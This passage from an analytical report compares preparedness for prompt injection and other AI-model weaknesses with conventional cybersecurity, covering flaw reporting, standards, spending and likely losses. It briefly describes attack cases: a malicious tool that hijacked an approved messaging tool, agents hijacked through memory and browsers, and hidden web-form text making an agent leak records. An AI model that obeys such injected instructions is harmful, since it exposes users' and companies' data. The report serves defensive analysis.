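| Measured risk | Good tests of models' abilities, poor figures on victims | Good evidence on finding flaws, very little on stopping intruders | Many tests, but the results are hard to compare |
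| Shared record | Good for flaws, patchy for attacks | Little public record of failures | Scattered across many reporting systems |
| Someone responsible | Fairly clear: suppliers write patches and owners install them | Fairly clear: the organisation that switches the system on | Often unclear between developer, supplier and customer |
| Money and staff | Most of the security budget, though small firms have little | Widespread use, but a shortage of skills | A small budget that is growing fast |

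These judgements are rough, and organisations vary a lot. Defensive AI does almost as badly as AI models, partly because much of it now runs on the same models.

### Remedies and tests

Ordinary software needs updates, but installing the right patch usually closes a flaw to AI agents and people alike. Prompt injection has no comparable fix. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that advises programmers on security, called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In the same month, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what a formal system can prove. NIST says the proof supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously.

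Companies can still limit what a misled model can do, although these limits sometimes fail. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a blog post, describes a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious tool changed how an agent used a messaging tool that its user had already approved, so asking for approval did not protect the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser assistant and an agent's stored memory.

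Testing is more advanced than the remedies, but even a large number of tests can mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. If a test team collects 10,000 successful attacks and 9,000 are near copies of each other, it has found at most about 1,000 different attacks, and a model trained on the whole collection is trained mostly against one of them.

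Tests of hacking ability are easier to interpret than tests of a model's own weaknesses, because an agent either takes control of a practice network or doesn't. When testers look for weaknesses in a model, they can try only the attacks they think of, so a low failure rate may partly reflect the attacks they missed.

### Who keeps the records?

Copy Fail, the Linux flaw, got a single CVE number that everyone could look up. AI flaws have no equally simple system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The systems covered different kinds of problem and collected different information, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know what options existed, or which one to use for a particular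 flaw.

Reporting an attack also takes more work when it succeeds against several companies' models, as some attacks in the Gray Swan competition did. Developers who receive a report don't usually pass it on, so the person who found the attack has to tell each developer separately. If six developers are affected and each report takes two hours, telling them all takes twelve hours, often unpaid. Someone who gives up after the first report may leave the other five unaware of the problem.

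Longpre and colleagues built a form for sending one report to several developers and coordinating bodies. They consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If developers adopt the form, it should greatly improve the record of flaws, though developers still can't write a patch for a prompt injection, even with a perfect report of it.

The CVE catalogue covers the hardware and software around AI models. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, sorts roughly 6,100 AI-related entries into overlapping groups. About half (3,127) concern graphics chips and other hardware, and 1,624 concern the frameworks that programmers use to build models. Even the 876 entries under "AI model security" include flaws in the software that runs and checks models. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text doesn't fit the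 catalogue's format well, because there is no repaired version to list.

### Who has to act?

Suppose someone hides text in a company's web form that makes an AI agent leak customer records. The model's developer could have trained it to resist such text better, the supplier of the agent platform could have blocked the route the data took, and the company could have given the agent access to fewer records. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to deal with the problem. Several groups also had to act on Copy Fail, but the kernel's programmers, the Linux distributors and the administrators all knew what they had to do.

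More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed such incidents at a NIST event in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin published in November, says the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need to be clarified. It also lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as future work.

People don't agree on what counts as an AI incident, according to a Gartner session reported by TechTarget. If an AI agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the cause could be an attack, a malfunction or a careless instruction. One company might record this as a security breach and another as an ordinary mistake, so nobody could work out how common attacks are by adding up their reports.

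NIST has published guides to handling ordinary cybersecurity incidents since 1991, with the latest revision in 2025, according to Nelson (2026) in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. It is only now planning to adapt this guidance to attacks on AI. NIST's presentation *AI Incident Management* lists that work as one of two initial projects, alongside advice on misuse and malfunctions.

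#### Young standards

NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It builds on an earlier NIST series and should provide a common vocabulary for later standards and practical guides, which will presumably take longer. NIST reports that people at a January workshop on its Cyber AI Profile asked for consistent terms and also asked how stable the Profile would be over time.

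The Profile covers attackers and defenders as well as AI models, so its slow progress doesn't show that preparation for model weaknesses is behind preparation in the other two areas. Companies also have some guidance. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and David C used them to organise the NCSC's advice on prompt injection. But a company can meet all these requirements and still have a model that sometimes follows instructions in a stranger's text.

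Competition could make this worse. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* warned that developers competing to offer a leading model might put fast releases ahead of security. The agency did not say how likely this was, although it gave a likelihood for most of its other judgements. For example, it judged that the growing use of AI in Britain would almost certainly give attackers more to exploit. Developers do sometimes slow down, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6 Astra for several weeks, but the published record does not show how often they decide against delaying a release.

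### Attention, money and staff

Security leaders were worried about AI systems well before the summer of 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey report published in January, says that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. However, the accompanying chart is about whether each risk had risen or fallen, so the 87% may be everyone who thought this risk had grown, including those who thought another had grown faster. The figure also doesn't measure how large the risk was.

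When asked about generative AI in particular, 34% of survey respondents were most concerned about data leaks and 29% about attackers' growing abilities. A year earlier, the figures were 22% and 47%. The survey came out before Mythos Preview and ARTEX, so attackers' growing abilities may well be the top concern again.

Companies have acted on some of this concern. The share that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year, which is fast for a security practice. But 24% check a tool only once, and that check can go out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model or the company connects it to new data. About a third have no process.

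Spending on securing AI is growing fast from a very low base. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, forecasts that this market will be worth $2.8 billion in 2026, up 83% in a year, and $4.8 billion in 2027. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner forecasts total security spending of $247.5 billion in 2026, so the market for securing AI is equal to just over 1% of that.

The contrast with spending on AI itself is much greater. Gartner puts AI spending at $2.67 trillion for 2026, as Software Strategies Blog also reports, so companies spend about $1 on securing AI for every $1,000 they spend on AI. More than half of AI spending in 2025 went on infrastructure, such as data centres. If the share is similar in 2026, companies still spend only about $2.40 on securing AI for every $1,000 they spend on AI excluding infrastructure.

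These ratios exaggerate the neglect somewhat. Gartner's forecast covers security products and services that companies buy, so it probably leaves out most of what developers spend on making their own models harder to mislead. It may also leave out ordinary access controls and logging tools, which do a lot to limit the damage from a hijacked agent.

Research spending is harder to measure. Around 2019, Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, estimated that about 1% of AI research spending went to security. He published no calculation with the estimate, and there seems to be no good recent equivalent. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), in a white paper on coordinating research funding, complains of a "fog" around current investments. Nobody can say confidently whether the share has risen, though total spending on AI has grown so much that even 1% would now be a large sum.

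Security teams also need enough people to spend their budgets well. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders and found that over 80% were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. But their teams now have to protect AI systems and defend against AI-assisted attacks on top of their existing work, and BCG concludes that the workload is growing faster than either budgets or staff.

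### Defenders inherit the weaknesses

In the World Economic Forum's survey, 77% of organisations used AI for cybersecurity, most often to detect phishing. An AI system that detects phishing has to read messages from attackers, who can use those messages to mislead it.

This makes the weaknesses of AI models more important than the number of attacks on chatbots would suggest. If companies respond to faster attackers by giving defensive agents more authority, they will rely more on the technology whose flaws are hardest to fix. They may still be right to do so, because a defensive agent that fails 1% of the time could be much better than an alert queue that nobody reads, as long as its failures don't let an intruder take over the whole network.

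### The old problems are not solved either

The attacks that increased in autumn 2026 exploited weaknesses that organisations had often overlooked for years. Better defences against prompt injection would not have helped most of the victims. Ransomware was still the top concern of chief information security officers in the World Economic Forum's survey, even though many respondents had noticed the growth in AI-related risks.

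People can be unprepared because they don't know what to do or because they haven't done it. Lack of knowledge is more clearly the problem with AI models. Companies usually know what to do about patches, passwords and network rules, but a company that never installs a patch is no safer than if the patch didn't exist.

This is a serious objection to the five checks, because ordinary security passes most of them and still fails to protect many victims. It has a shared catalogue of flaws, a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and official guidance dating back to 1991. Yet only 32% of British businesses in the 2025 government survey had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, half the share of organisations in the Forum's survey that check their AI tools. The two groups are very different, since the Forum counts employers with as many as 1,000 staff as small, but a large company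 that reviews its chatbots carefully can also have an unpatched server.

Much of what goes wrong with AI may turn out to be equally ordinary. The analyst in the Gartner session predicted that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would come from violations of a company's own policies, such as sharing too much information, rather than from malicious attacks. In its August forecast, Gartner expected that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. It didn't give separate figures for the two, which would have been useful because companies already know how to fix weak access controls.

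Governments were not fully prepared for AI-assisted attackers either. In May 2025 the NCSC thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. By December 2026 two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardest range without human help. The range had no human defenders, so the forecast could still prove right about real targets. The recently announced weaknesses in cryptography also complicate the answer, because the remedy exists but will take years to install.

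The answer partly depends on the organisation. A small manufacturer with an old server and no AI agents should worry about the server. A software company whose agents read customers' messages and can issue refunds may well be least prepared for the model's weaknesses, particularly if it already patches its software quickly.

### Few losses, or late adoption?

Conventional cyberattacks have caused far more recorded harm than attacks on AI models. NotPetya alone cost at least ten billion dollars, whereas the best-known prompt injections have been demonstrations by researchers.

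Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection. About 1,700 breaches of that size would match the cost of NotPetya. Nobody can work out the total cost from the average without knowing how many breaches there were, and the public record contains very few.

The low losses may partly reflect real safety, since models have become harder to hijack and companies keep many of them away from payments and critical systems. But skilled people still find attacks that work in tests, so the tests give little reason to think that models' resistance to attack is the main cause. Criminals may have had no need to attack AI models while stolen passwords and unpatched servers worked so well.

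Losses could rise as more companies adopt AI agents, even if the models get no worse. Suppose that 1,000 companies have an agent that can pay invoices, that attackers try to mislead each company's agent once a year, and that 1% of attempts succeed, at a cost of $50,000 each. The total loss is $500,000 a year, which few people outside those companies would notice. If 100,000 companies adopt the same agent, the loss rises to $50 million. To keep it at $500,000, developers would have to cut the attackers' success rate to 0.01%.

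SQL injection followed a similar path, peaking more than a decade after people first described it. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so a delay of the same length would put the peak of these attacks in 2033 or later. Companies are adopting AI much faster than they built database-driven websites, so the peak could come sooner. It might also never come, if developers and companies use the time better than website owners did.

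Attempts may already be increasing. Check Point, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. Some of these detections may be failed attacks or false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would produce a similar figure without any attacks. False alarms are less likely to explain the rise, unless Check Point changed its detector or its mix of customers.

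Better reporting would help settle the question. Longpre and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan are beginning to require reports of incidents. If those reports improve and companies let agents make payments and change important records, but losses stay low, the models and the limits around them are probably working. If reported losses rise quickly, it will matter whether they rise faster than the use of agents, because better reporting alone would also raise the numbers.
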